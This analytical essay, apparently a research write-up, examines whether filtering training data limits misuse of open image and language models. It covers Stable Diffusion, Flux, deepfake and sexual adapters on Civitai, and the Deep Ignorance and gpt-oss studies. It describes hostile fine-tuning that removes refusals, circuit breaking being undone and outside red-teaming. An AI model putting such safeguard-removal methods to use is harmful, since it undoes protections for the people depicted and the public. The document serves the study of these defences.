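Stability AI responded to the complaints within about two weeks, releasing version 2.1 on 7 December 2022. It said the adjusted filter still removed adult content but was "less aggressive" and made fewer mistakes. It also promised better anatomy and hands and a wider range of art styles.

The model card shows how large the adjustment was. Stability AI took version 2.0 and trained it for another 55,000 steps at the old threshold of 0.1, then for 155,000 steps at 0.98. At the new threshold the company removed an image only if the detector was almost certain that it was unsafe. A picture with a score of 0.97 stayed in. (The card's own section on training data still gives only the figure of 0.1, so a reader who went straight there would miss the change.)

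How much sexual material returned to the training data depends on how the detector scored it. If nearly all pornography scored above 0.98, the company's description was accurate and the change mostly restored images such as swimmers and portraits. If many explicit images scored a little lower, version 2.1 was trained on them. Version 2.1's 197 detections, against 376 for version 1.4, suggest that it was still considerably less likely to generate nudity, but *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* did not also test version 2.0, so the effect of the looser threshold alone is unclear.

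The card lists a batch of 2,048 images per step, so the model would have processed about 317 million images over the 155,000 steps of the repair, including many repeats. Stability AI was improving its pictures of people in general and making other changes, so this figure doesn't measure how much training it would take to restore sexual content. Still, the company used far more computing power to correct the side effects of its own filter than a hobbyist has available.

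### SDXL and its training data

In July 2023 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a much larger model that made better pictures and used two text encoders, one of them OpenAI's original CLIP. People soon used it heavily to make sexual images, and many observers took this as a sign that Stability AI had given up on filtering.

The public evidence on whether SDXL was trained on sexual images is limited and conflicting. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the model's technical report, *SDXL* (2023), gives no details about sexual content in the training data. They write that Stability AI "appears to have reverted" to training on such content after the backlash, and cite the sharp rise in sexual use. In *Stable Safety*, however, the company says it applies "robust filters" to the training data of every version of Stable Diffusion that it developed exclusively. SDXL seems to qualify,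 since neither Runway nor the Munich university group took part. But the page is a general policy statement that gives no filtering threshold and doesn't name SDXL.

Both accounts could be partly true. If Stability AI filtered at 0.98, as it did in the last stage of version 2.1, it could say that it had filtered its data and still leave a good deal of nudity in. This is only a guess. The company's only specific public promise about the data before the release was about copyright. In May 2023, Stability AI (2023) told the US House of Representatives that it would honour artists' requests to opt out of upcoming versions.

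### Three generations on Civitai

Kamachee and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1, Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL on Civitai about three years after version 2 came out. They calculated the ratio of derivatives tagged NSFW to other derivatives. They also searched for images using three common words for nudity and added up the results.

The paper uses "ratio" in two senses. In its comparison of video models, a ratio is a model's share of all the NSFW material divided by its share of all the other material. Each set of shares adds up to 100%, so these ratios cannot all be below 1. The three ratios for Stable Diffusion are all below 1, so they must be the number of NSFW derivatives divided by the number of other derivatives, which also fits the paper's wording. If there are *N* NSFW derivatives and the ratio is *r*, there are *N*/*r* other derivatives, and the NSFW share of the total is *r*/(1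 + *r*).

| | Version 1.x | Version 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW derivatives | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Ratio of NSFW to other derivatives | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other derivatives (calculated) | about 75,700 | about 930 | about 27,600 |
| All derivatives (calculated) | about 112,700 | about 1,100 | about 46,600 |
| NSFW share of all derivatives (calculated) | 33% | 17% | 41% |
| Results of the three image searches | over 179,345 | 128 | over 300,000 |

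Version 2 has about 200 times fewer NSFW derivatives than version 1. That number is the product of two others, the fall in derivatives of every kind and the fall in the NSFW share:

37,075 / 186 ≈ (112,700 / 1,100) × (33% / 17%) ≈ 100 × 2

Most of the fall in sexual derivatives is therefore not specific to sexual content. People built about a hundred times fewer derivatives of version 2 than of version 1, and those they did build were half as likely to be sexual. Even non-sexual derivatives fell about 80-fold. If people had modified version 2 as often as version 1, and its NSFW share had stayed at its actual, lower level, it would have about 18,800 sexual derivatives, or about half as many as version 1.

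The conclusion would hold even if this reading of the ratio is wrong. If the ratio is instead NSFW derivatives as a fraction of all derivatives, the total would have fallen 80-fold and the NSFW share by a factor of about 2.5.

The image searches show an even larger gap, at least 1,400-fold between versions 1 and 2. Civitai stops counting at 100,000 results per search, so the true numbers for version 1 and SDXL are higher. The same image can also be counted under more than one search word. Kamachee and colleagues give no matching count of non-sexual images, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from version 2's general unpopularity and how much from a lower share of sexual images. The searches returned fewer than one result per NSFW derivative for version 2, about five for version 1 and about 16 for SDXL. Apparently the few sexual derivatives of version 2 were not used much either.

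The SDXL figures depend on what counts as SDXL. Some SDXL fine-tunes became so popular that people build on them as if they were separate base models. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), which examined 63,288 adapters, counts these model families as SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues list their search terms for versions 1 and 2 but not for SDXL, so it is unclear whether they did the same. If they did not, SDXL's total is larger than they report.

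### Did the filter cause the fall?

Kamachee and colleagues call Stable Diffusion 2 an "empirical success story" for data filtering, though they accept that changes in architecture and the community's preferences may also have contributed. The association is strong, but it is harder to tell how much of it the filter caused.

People preferred to build on version 1 even after version 2 came out. Version 2's short life explains little of this, since it was Stability AI's newest main image model for eight months and version 1 had held that position for only three. Civitai opened in the same month that version 2 came out, so people uploaded nearly all of the site's version 1 derivatives when they could have been working with version 2. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) still found version 1.5 to be the most common base for adapters on Civitai.

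The new text encoder is a more serious rival explanation. It worked poorly with prompts that people had spent months learning to write, including many with no sexual content, and it made the growing number of version 1 adapters incompatible with version 2. Both effects would discourage people from modifying the model for any purpose, which is consistent with the 80-fold fall in non-sexual derivatives.

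In December 2022, Stability AI released version 2.1 with a looser filter and the same encoder. If the strict filter had been the main thing keeping people away, they should have returned in large numbers, but versions 2.0 and 2.1 together have about 1,100 derivatives. This test is imperfect, because most of version 2.1's training used the strict filter and many users had already made up their minds about version 2.

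The filter may also have driven away users who had no interest in pornography, because it removed ordinary pictures of people, which many users want to generate. A third of version 1's derivatives on Civitai are sexual, so a model that put off their makers would also lose some of the hobby's busiest contributors. Others may have stayed with version 1 for its adapters and the advice available. If so, the filter caused much more than the twofold fall in the NSFW share, perhaps most of the 200-fold fall. But it would have done so by making the model unattractive to almost everyone, and a developer can prevent misuse just as well by not releasing a model.

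NSFW derivatives rose about 100-fold from version 2 to SDXL, because derivatives of all kinds rose about 42-fold and the NSFW share rose about two and a half times. If Stability AI did stop filtering, sexual use fell when the filter was introduced and rose when it was removed. But SDXL also made better pictures and brought back OpenAI's encoder, so, as in the first comparison, the effect of filtering can't be separated from that of other changes. The argument is also partly circular, because Kamachee and colleagues infer that SDXL's data contained sexual images partly from how people used the model, and then count that use as evidence of what such data does. If Stability AI did filter SDXL's data well, as it says, the lesson would be nearly the opposite, since a filtered model would have attracted more than 19,000 sexual derivatives once it was good enough to be worth modifying.

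Whatever the cause, fewer sexual derivatives of version 2 do not mean that people made fewer sexual images. Most people who wanted such images seem to have switched models or stayed with version 1, which was free and already did what they wanted. Filtering version 2 didn't take away the tools they had, but it may have denied them a better one for up to eight months, since SDXL shows how much sexual use an attractive new model can draw.

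Modifiers could easily keep using version 1, which also explains why the predicted quick repair of version 2 mostly did not happen. Version 2 was worth repairing only if it was clearly better than version 1, and the collapse in non-sexual derivatives suggests that most modifiers did not think it was better, even for purposes the filter was not meant to affect. They would have had no reason to repair it even if the repair had taken only an afternoon, so the low count of 186 sexual derivatives is poor evidence that filtering made the repair difficult.

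## 2024: Stable Diffusion 3, Flux and deepfake derivatives

Stability AI released its next major open-weight image model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, on 12 June 2024. The company said it had filtered the training data, but the model drew human bodies so badly that many users treated it as a joke. In August, Black Forest Labs, a start-up whose founders had helped create Stable Diffusion, released Flux, which soon became the base for thousands of derivatives that depict real people. Black Forest Labs did not say in Flux's model card whether it had filtered the training data, so the two releases may not be a case of a filtered model failing and an unfiltered one succeeding.

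### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

According to Stability AI's Q&A page *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, the model offered "best-in-class photorealism" and overcame many of the usual faults in hands and faces. The company also said that it had used filtered datasets, added "embedded safeguards" and trained the model to resist requests that broke its rules. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* quotes a March 2024 research paper as saying that the company used detectors to filter out explicit images before training. That description gives no threshold, so outsiders could not tell whether the filter was as strict as version 2.0's or as loose as 2.1's.

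Users soon posted pictures of people with mangled hands, upside-down bodies or three legs. Images of women lying on grass were so bad that they became a running joke. One user quoted in PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) got about one decent image in 20 attempts. The same article reports that the model was good at rendering written words, a long-standing weakness of image generators.

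Most people who speculated about why Stable Diffusion 3 generated humans badly blamed a filter for adult content, according to Techzine's *Stable Diffusion 3 is a step back for AI images of humans*. The article noted that version 2's filter had also made that model worse at generating them. Justin Maier, the founder of Civitai, agreed, writing that the problem was safety, "but not safety for us—safety for Stability AI", meaning protection from liability. 404 Media's reporter did not know whether the theory was right, and Stability AI did not answer his questions.

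Maier had made the same complaint about SDXL in December 2023, saying that Stability AI had filtered adult content out of that model's data. However, he did not work at Stability AI, and Civitai had a commercial interest in the idea that adult content improves models.

Stability AI gave its own account a few weeks after the launch, which The Decoder reported in *Stability AI apologizes for disappointing Stable Diffusion 3*. The company said that the model had beaten SDXL in internal tests of detail, variety and overall quality, but that users had found weaknesses in certain poses and in words that were rare in the training data. This is compatible with the users' theory, since a strict filter could have made some poses rare. A nudity detector probably flags more pictures of people lying down than standing up.

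### Separating the filter from other faults

Several other things could have caused the deformed bodies. According to the model card, *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, Stability AI first trained the model on a billion images, then on 30 million chosen for their looks and three million examples of people's preferences. A mistake at either later stage could have damaged a sound model, as could the training to resist unsafe requests. The model was also fairly small, with two billion parameters compared with more than three billion for SDXL and eight billion for the "Large" version that Stability AI kept on its own servers. Unfinished training is another possibility. In the discussion *Recurring bigasp flesh monstrosities*, somebody reported deformed bodies from a community-trained model, and the model's maker replied that it had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, a late stage of training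 that rewards good outputs.

The clearest test would be to train the same model twice, once with the filter and once without, and compare the human bodies each version generates. Only a company with a large budget could do that at full size, though a smaller pair of models would still be informative. A less expensive option for Stability AI would have been to compare copies of the model saved before and after its safety training. If bodies were already deformed before the safety training, it was not the cause. The company could also have compared Medium with Large. If it trained both on the same filtered data and only Medium generated deformed bodies, the filter cannot be the whole explanation.

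Outsiders had the weights, so they could have tested whether the nudity filter was the cause by comparing two kinds of poses. The filter should do more damage to poses that are common in sexual images, such as lying down, than to poses that are just as rare overall but seldom sexual, such as climbing a ladder. If the model drew both equally badly, the filter would be a less likely cause. Users did produce some evidence, but it is ambiguous. Some of them got better bodies by telling the model to keep sexual content out of the picture, which is odd if the filter had removed all such content, since a model cannot easily avoid something it never learned. Some explicit images may have survived the filter, or the safety training may have taught the model to distort anything that resembled them.

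In October 2024 Stability AI released version 3.5 and illustrated the announcement with a woman lying on grass. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* quotes the company's admission that the June model "didn't fully meet our standards or our communities' expectations". The company also encouraged people to fine-tune the new version and sell what they made. Stability AI did not say whether it had changed the filter, so the improvement does not settle whether filtering caused the June model's errors in depicting bodies. If the filter stayed the same, the errors had another cause.

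Uptake of Stable Diffusion 3 is no better evidence, because the licence also put people off. On 17 June, five days after the release, Civitai temporarily banned all Stable Diffusion 3 models from its site. It said the licence might give Stability AI, or any later buyer of its rights, power over derivatives and even over other models trained on the output. Stability AI then revised the terms so that individuals and companies with annual revenue under a million dollars paid nothing, but by then Civitai and two partners had announced a project to build their own open models. People who skipped Stable Diffusion 3 may have objected to how it drew bodies, to its licence or to both. There was no comparable licence dispute when people abandoned Stable Diffusion 2.

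### The release of Flux

The main downloadable version of Flux, FLUX.1 [dev], has 12 billion parameters, six times as many as Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Its model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]*, forbids using the model for "non-consensual nudity or illegal pornographic content" but does not mention filtering the training data, and neither does a July 2026 copy of the card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]*. The company may have filtered the data without saying so. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) covers the whole Flux family and says the company takes steps to filter out "harmful and illegal content", which could mean anything from removing known CSAM to removing all nudity.

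Black Forest Labs joined the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in March 2025, which gave it access to tools for recognising known abuse images (IWF, 2025). A few months later it released FLUX.1 Kontext, an image-editing model, and said it had filtered the model's training data for NSFW content, according to NVIDIA's *FLUX.1-Kontext-dev* (2025). It is unclear whether it had filtered the original Flux's training data in the same way.

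By October 2024, about two months after Flux's release, Hugging Face listed 6,168 adapters for FLUX.1 [dev] and counted over a million downloads a month.

### Deepfakes on Demand

Many of these adapters depict real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted such derivatives in two ways, using only names, descriptions and other published data, without generating any images.

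Civitai hosted 34,439 models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", and four-fifths were LoRA adapters. They had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of over 400 downloads each. The tag is misleading, since more than a thousand of the models also had a tag for Instagram and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the models, and one account had uploaded 975 of them. The accounts received roughly $1,500 in tips on the site altogether, so tips can hardly have been their main motive.

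Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month of Flux's release, and reached almost 2,400 in December. To see which base models people were using, the researchers took a second sample of 15,349 derivatives from Civitai and Hugging Face and labelled them by hand. They called a derivative a deepfake if it was meant to depict an identifiable person, and sexual if its name contained certain words or it depicted someone who had appeared in pornography. About 96% of the deepfakes in this sample depicted women.

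| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives in the sample | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Deepfakes | 810 (7.3%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Deepfakes, Civitai only | 11% | 35% |
| Sexual derivatives | 411 (3.7%) | 208 (4.8%) |
| Both sexual and deepfake | 127 | 130 |
| Sexual share of downloads, Civitai | 3.4% | 12% |
| Sexual share of downloads, Hugging Face | 9.3% | 12.6% |

The share of deepfakes among new Flux adapters on Civitai rose from month to month, reaching 44.3% in December 2024. After only five months, the Flux deepfakes in the sample had nearly as many downloads as the Stable Diffusion ones, about 722,000 compared with 759,000.

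The researchers drew this second sample by searching for models with "Flux", "Stable Diffusion" or "SD" in the name, which makes the comparison less exact than it looks. The sample contains fewer than 1,900 deepfakes from Civitai, about 5% of the number tagged "Celebrity" there, so most uploaders evidently don't put the base model in the name. An uploader who had already published an adapter of an actress for Stable Diffusion would have good reason to add "Flux" to the name of a Flux version, which would inflate Flux's share.

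The Stable Diffusion sample also goes back to 2022, when people uploaded far fewer deepfakes, while everything made for Flux dates from August 2024 or later. Comparing only uploads from the same months would be fairer. The researchers also dropped Civitai models with fewer than 250 downloads and Hugging Face models with fewer than ten a month. An adapter uploaded in December had only weeks to reach 250, so if deepfakes gain downloads faster than other adapters, the December figure is too high. There is probably still a real difference, because a threefold gap on Civitai is large, but the exact ratio of 29% to 7.3% shouldn't be relied on heavily.

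The first count is more reliable. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) used a different label, Civitai's own "person of interest" flag, and found 33,804 adapters of real people, 15% of all adapters on the site. Both figures exclude private collections and predate Civitai's 2025 ban on models of real people.

### Faces and the nudity filter

A model trained on data with every nude removed could still be an excellent base for deepfakes, because the filter leaves in millions of ordinary portraits. The model learns from these how faces vary, how they look from the side and how light falls on them. Someone then needs only a few clothed photographs of a person to train an adapter that reproduces that person's face. They supply these photographs after the model's release, so no filter on the original data can remove them.

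Blocking this during training would require removing most pictures of people, which would make the model useless for much of what people want from an image generator. If the text encoder hasn't learned celebrities' names, as was largely true of version 2's, users can't generate a famous face by typing the name. This doesn't protect private people, because typing their names wouldn't have produced their faces anyway.

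Filtering nudity from training data can still make sexual deepfakes harder to produce, but different people can supply the likeness and the nudity. Someone can train an adapter on holiday photographs of a classmate, without any sexual images, and upload it. Anyone who downloads it can then use it with a derivative model that generates nudity. Hawkins and colleagues mention stricter filtering before training as a possible remedy but expect it to achieve little, because local fine-tuning is so easy. They did not test this, and could not have done so with their data, because nobody outside Black Forest Labs knew what was in Flux's training set.

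The division of labour also makes it hard to count the adapters intended for sexual images. Civitai allowed adapters of real people at the time but prohibited sexual pictures of them, so uploaders had good reason to show only clothed examples. Few "Celebrity" models were tagged for nudity, but 14.5% were tagged "sexy" and 2,975 had a tag identifying the subject as a pornographic performer.

### How people used Flux for sexual content

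Users' opinions of Flux as a base for sexual images are harder to establish than their opinions of Stable Diffusion 3, and download figures are the best substitute available. At first sight, the table above suggests that Flux was fairly popular for this purpose, since sexual derivatives made up 12% of its Civitai downloads, compared with 3.4% for Stable Diffusion.

Most of these derivatives, however, were adapters for generating images of pornographic performers. Excluding the 130 that were also deepfakes leaves 78 sexual derivatives of Flux, or 1.8% of its sample, and the same exclusion leaves 284 for Stable Diffusion, or 2.6%. People who modified Flux were therefore somewhat less likely than those who modified Stable Diffusion to add general sexual content, but far more likely to add a particular person's likeness.

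Sexual adapters for Flux on Civitai averaged about 2,600 downloads each, more than twice the average for all Flux adapters in the sample. For Stable Diffusion, the two averages were almost equal. The difference may have arisen because Flux drew nudity poorly and few people had made adapters to fix this, so each one was downloaded often. A simpler possible explanation is that well-known performers are popular subjects. The published totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

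An adapter's name shows only a fraction of what it has learned. Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most downloaded models on Civitai, many of which still contained text from the captions of their training images. Among those with readable captions, about half had at least one caption term from a "sex" category, and 5.6% had terms that typically refer to sexualised depictions of minors. One term was enough for a model to be counted, so these figures include adapters with mostly innocent training data. Even so, half is far more than the 4% or 5% that Hawkins and colleagues found by reading names.

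### The growth of sexual images on Civitai

Wagner and Cetinic also collected data on more than 40 million images posted on Civitai. The NSFW share rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% at the end of 2024.

Flux cannot account for much of this increase. An earlier study cited by Wagner and Cetinic found that the share was 56% in October 2023 and 73% in April 2024. If the two studies counted in the same way, over four-fifths of the rise came before Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium were released, while people were building on Stable Diffusion 1 and SDXL.

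The 80% figure includes suggestive pictures as well as pornography. Civitai sorts images into five levels, modelled loosely on film ratings, and Wagner and Cetinic count everything above the mildest level as NSFW in their analysis of the people depicted. Civitai assigns the levels with automatic classifiers and some human review, and such classifiers wrongly flag images of women more often than images of men. In the sample that Wagner and Cetinic checked, women outnumbered men by about six to one. These errors affect the estimated NSFW share more than its trend, unless Civitai changed how it classified images during the period studied. People post only some of the images they make, so the NSFW share of all generated images is unknown.

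### Retraining a whole model

An adapter can add one body part or pose, but training a model to generate sexual imagery in general takes a larger project, like the one Unstable Diffusion tried to finance in 2022. The best-known success is Pony Diffusion, a community retraining of SDXL on cartoon and anime pictures, many of them sexual. By January 2025 it was among the ten most downloaded full models on Civitai, according to Wagner and Cetinic. Other people had made add-ons for it, including three of the site's 30 most downloaded. One of these was the second most popular add-on on the site, with 520,000 downloads.

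Pony Diffusion shows that volunteers can change a base model so much that others treat it as a new one. Its popularity reflects more than demand for sexual content, since it also handled some drawing styles and characters better than SDXL, and the second most popular add-on was a collection of styles. Accounts of SDXL's training data conflict, so it is unclear how much Pony Diffusion's makers had to restore. A later project, Chroma, applied the same approach to a version of Flux.

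Once a community has finished retraining a model, users can compare the next filtered model with the best community-retrained one instead of a company's best unfiltered release. Pony Diffusion, for example, gave people who wanted sexual drawings a good reason to stay with the SDXL family when Flux arrived.

### Did restoring beat switching?

In the simple model of the user's choice, users restore a filtered model's lost abilities when it is much better than any unfiltered model and the repair takes little effort. Flux seems to meet the first condition. Its developer ranked it second in quality only to the company's own closed version, and the quick appearance of many adapters suggests that users were impressed.

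The deepfake adapters are nevertheless a poor example of restoring filtered content. Black Forest Labs had not removed a private person's face from Flux, and other developers' models lacked it too. Every base model needed an adapter for that face, and adding it took roughly the same effort on each, so people had reason to pick the model that produced the most convincing pictures. This explains why a better model attracted deepfakes so quickly, which would have happened with or without a nudity filter.

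Sexual content fits the case better, but only partly. Some people added it to Flux, and many downloaded the results, but others stayed with models that could already produce it. Nearly two years after Flux came out, Wang and colleagues' collection contained fewer derivatives of Flux than of either SDXL or the much older Stable Diffusion 1 and 2. Hardware may be part of the reason, since Flux has 12 billion parameters and is harder to run on a home computer than the older models.

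### Flux after 2024

Black Forest Labs put far more effort into safeguards for FLUX.2, which it released in late 2025, and described them in detail. In *FLUX.2-dev*, the model card for the largest open version, the company says it filtered several categories of NSFW content and known CSAM from the training data, then fine-tuned the model repeatedly to suppress CSAM and NCII. The licence requires anyone who uses the model to run filters or review the output by hand. The company says it may check known operators at random, but it can hardly check people who run the model at home.

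The company also paid an outside firm, Cinder, to attack the models before release. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports the results of nearly 4,000 requests, some with pictures to alter. Human reviewers judged the output. The five FLUX.2 models produced violating images less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models, including models from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Black Forest Labs has an interest in how its models compare with its competitors', but most developers of open image models have published less.

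According to the same report, safety training after the main training run cut the number of successful attacks by 77% to 98% in models whose data the company had already filtered. Much of the measured safety therefore came from behaviour trained into a finished model, which further fine-tuning tends to erode. Cinder's test did not measure resistance to fine-tuning or to adapters. Black Forest Labs acknowledges this and says it expects its safeguards to raise the skill, data and computing power that an attacker needs.

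Counts of derivatives don't fill the gap. In June 2026 Hugging Face listed 65 adapters for FLUX.2 [dev], about 1% of the number FLUX.1 [dev] had gathered in its first two months. But FLUX.2 [dev] has 32 billion parameters, too many for most hobbyists to retrain, and the company offers much smaller versions that are easier to adapt. FLUX.2 [dev] can also copy a character from a reference picture, and the company advertises "No need for finetuning" on its model card, so a small number of adapters no longer means that few people are depicting real individuals. Anyone who finds the new safeguards a nuisance can also keep using FLUX.1 [dev], which had about 620,000 downloads a month in July 2026, nearly twice as many as FLUX.2 [dev] had a month earlier.

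The newest open version, from October 2026, is much easier to modify. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), it has 5.6 billion parameters, runs on a graphics card with eight gigabytes of memory, and comes with a base model "built for fine-tuning". *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the company's summary of FLUX 3's training data for the European Union, calls the images "safety-filtered" without saying what the filter removed. Because easy retraining is one of the model's selling points, the safeguards have to make harmful retraining difficult without hindering other uses of fine-tuning.

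## August 2025: Language models trained without dangerous knowledge

In August 2025 two groups reported the results of deliberately retraining filtered language models for harm. Researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit, and the British government's AI Security Institute trained small models with and without text related to biological weapons. The filtered models withstood far more hostile fine-tuning than models with other defences. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for harm before releasing it, and found no sign that reducing the biology in its original training data had made much difference.

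### Refusals and missing knowledge

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Nearly all of its factual knowledge comes from this stage. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the result of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around capabilities that have barely changed. A little more training can remove this wrapper.

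If a model never encountered a subject in training, removing its refusals should not expose knowledge of that subject. This reasoning is plausible but not conclusive, because a filter can miss documents. Casper and colleagues also point to research suggesting that language models can infer things their training data only implies, so a model might piece together some of the missing knowledge from harmless texts.

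### A filter in two stages

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology. The questions cover facts related to weapons work but fairly harmless in themselves, so researchers can use them openly as a stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge.

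The first stage of the filter checked each document against a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a large language model had picked out from 15,231 scientific papers on the target subjects. It flagged any document with at least two of those terms for further checking. Over 90% of documents were not flagged, which reduced the computation required.

In the second stage, a small language model scored each suspect document for how likely it was to contain the target knowledge. The researchers had trained this classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. They discarded any document that scored above 0.0105. That is roughly a tenth of the threshold that Stability AI called conservative for Stable Diffusion 2.0, although scores from different classifiers are not directly comparable.

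The researchers mainly studied two versions of the filter. The strong filter used only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged, about 8% of the total in the main part of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final part. The weak filter did the same in the main part, but in the final part it sent flagged documents to the classifier, which kept nearly half of them.

Both versions removed a good deal of harmless text. In another run, the researchers used the classifier throughout with a threshold of 0.5. It removed only 0.94% of documents from the main part of pretraining, compared with 8.42% for the blocklist alone, so most of what the blocklist removed was probably ordinary biology and medicine. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they regard better filters as an engineering problem that others can solve.

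Filtering added very little to the cost of training. The researchers put the computation for one model at

8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹ parameters) × (5.5 × 10¹¹ tokens) ≈ 3.14 × 10²² operations,

where 8.32 is the number of operations per parameter and token that they measured in their own runs. The most expensive version of the filter, with the classifier working throughout, took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% as much. The weak filter took 0.61%. The cost of filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model that learns from it, so for a model ten times as large, trained on the same text, the share would fall to about 0.08%. These figures leave out the expert labour behind the labelled papers, which the researchers took from the makers of WMDP-Bio.

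### Effects on knowledge and general ability

The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using the same design, so the models differed only in their training text. Nobody outside Stability AI could make this comparison for Stable Diffusion 3. The researchers could afford it because their models were small. A computing contract worth $476,000 covered all the pretraining runs.

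A model can beat random guessing on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the researchers gave three other language models the answers without the questions, all three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 items, so the researchers removed those items from the multiple-choice test. They also used a second, harder test, in which the model never sees the four answers together. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and count the most probable one as its choice.

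| | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Biothreat questions, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge, 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

Filtering lowered the models' scores to about chance on the harder test, but removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance on the multiple-choice test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the filtered models were still using cues in the wording of the answers. They also tested whether the filtered models did badly because they had seen fewer exam questions. Extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models by about two percentage points each, so unfamiliarity with the format did not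 explain the filtered models' lower scores.

General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading comprehension test, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model. The strong filter lowered the average score by about half a percentage point.

### Ten thousand steps of hostile fine-tuning

The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 24,453 scientific papers about the target subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. In the earlier studies they found, comparable attacks ran for at most 3,000 steps, and most for far fewer.

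The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest defences a developer can add to a finished model. Circuit breaking trains the model to scramble its own internal processing of text on an unwanted subject. Before any tampering, the two approaches did about equally well. Under hostile fine-tuning, the filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as those with circuit breaking. Even benign fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous subject. Filtering therefore also protects against the accidental loss of safeguards that makes refusal training unreliable.

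The longest attack ran for 10,000 steps, so that figure does not show exactly how much fine-tuning it takes to break the defence. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resisting attacks of up to that length. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same result less favourably, as the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover what the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues were testing their own defence, and they concede that a better attack might break it sooner. They published the models, so others can test them with different attacks.

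The experiment has other limits. The models were much weaker than leading models, even those of the same size, had no training as chatbots and handled only text. A model that barely reaches 50% on the standard version of a quiz is also far from able to help anyone in a laboratory. Some later work suggests that the effect does not weaken as models get larger. Maiwald and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of language models, with up to 1.8 billion and 5 billion parameters, in which filtering held back larger models more than smaller ones.

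The researchers also tried teaching models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the scientific papers to include errors and mixed these versions into the training data. This slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test, but on other tests it often raised the models' scores. The researchers guess that even wrong biology made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them pick plausible answers.

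### Supplying the missing information

To measure how well a filtered model can use information supplied in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the summary, which contained the answer. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well on the open-book version.

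Circuit breaking helped in the open-book test because it impaired the models' handling of the subject even when the answer was provided. Models with both data filtering and circuit breaking did best overall. But when the researchers combined hostile fine-tuning with the open-book test, every defence failed, even the two together.

How much this matters depends on how much help a model gives beyond what a search engine provides. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it without the model. That is reassuring only if the document is easy to find and understand. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that a model trained on a subject might search it better than one that was not. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. If it is true, filtering still reduces how much a model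 with web access can help, though by less than the closed-book scores suggest.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes, the larger with about 117 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. It reused a filter it had made for GPT-4o, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues add in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. The company then trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

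Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI then tested malicious fine-tuning on the larger model. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate on them close to zero without damaging its other abilities. Hobbyists have since published their own uncensored versions. The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

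For biology, they trained gpt-oss on expert material and on using a web browser. It improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it could look things up. It became very good at answering written questions but stayed below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They mainly compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average, though SecureBio judged o3 more reliable and thorough.

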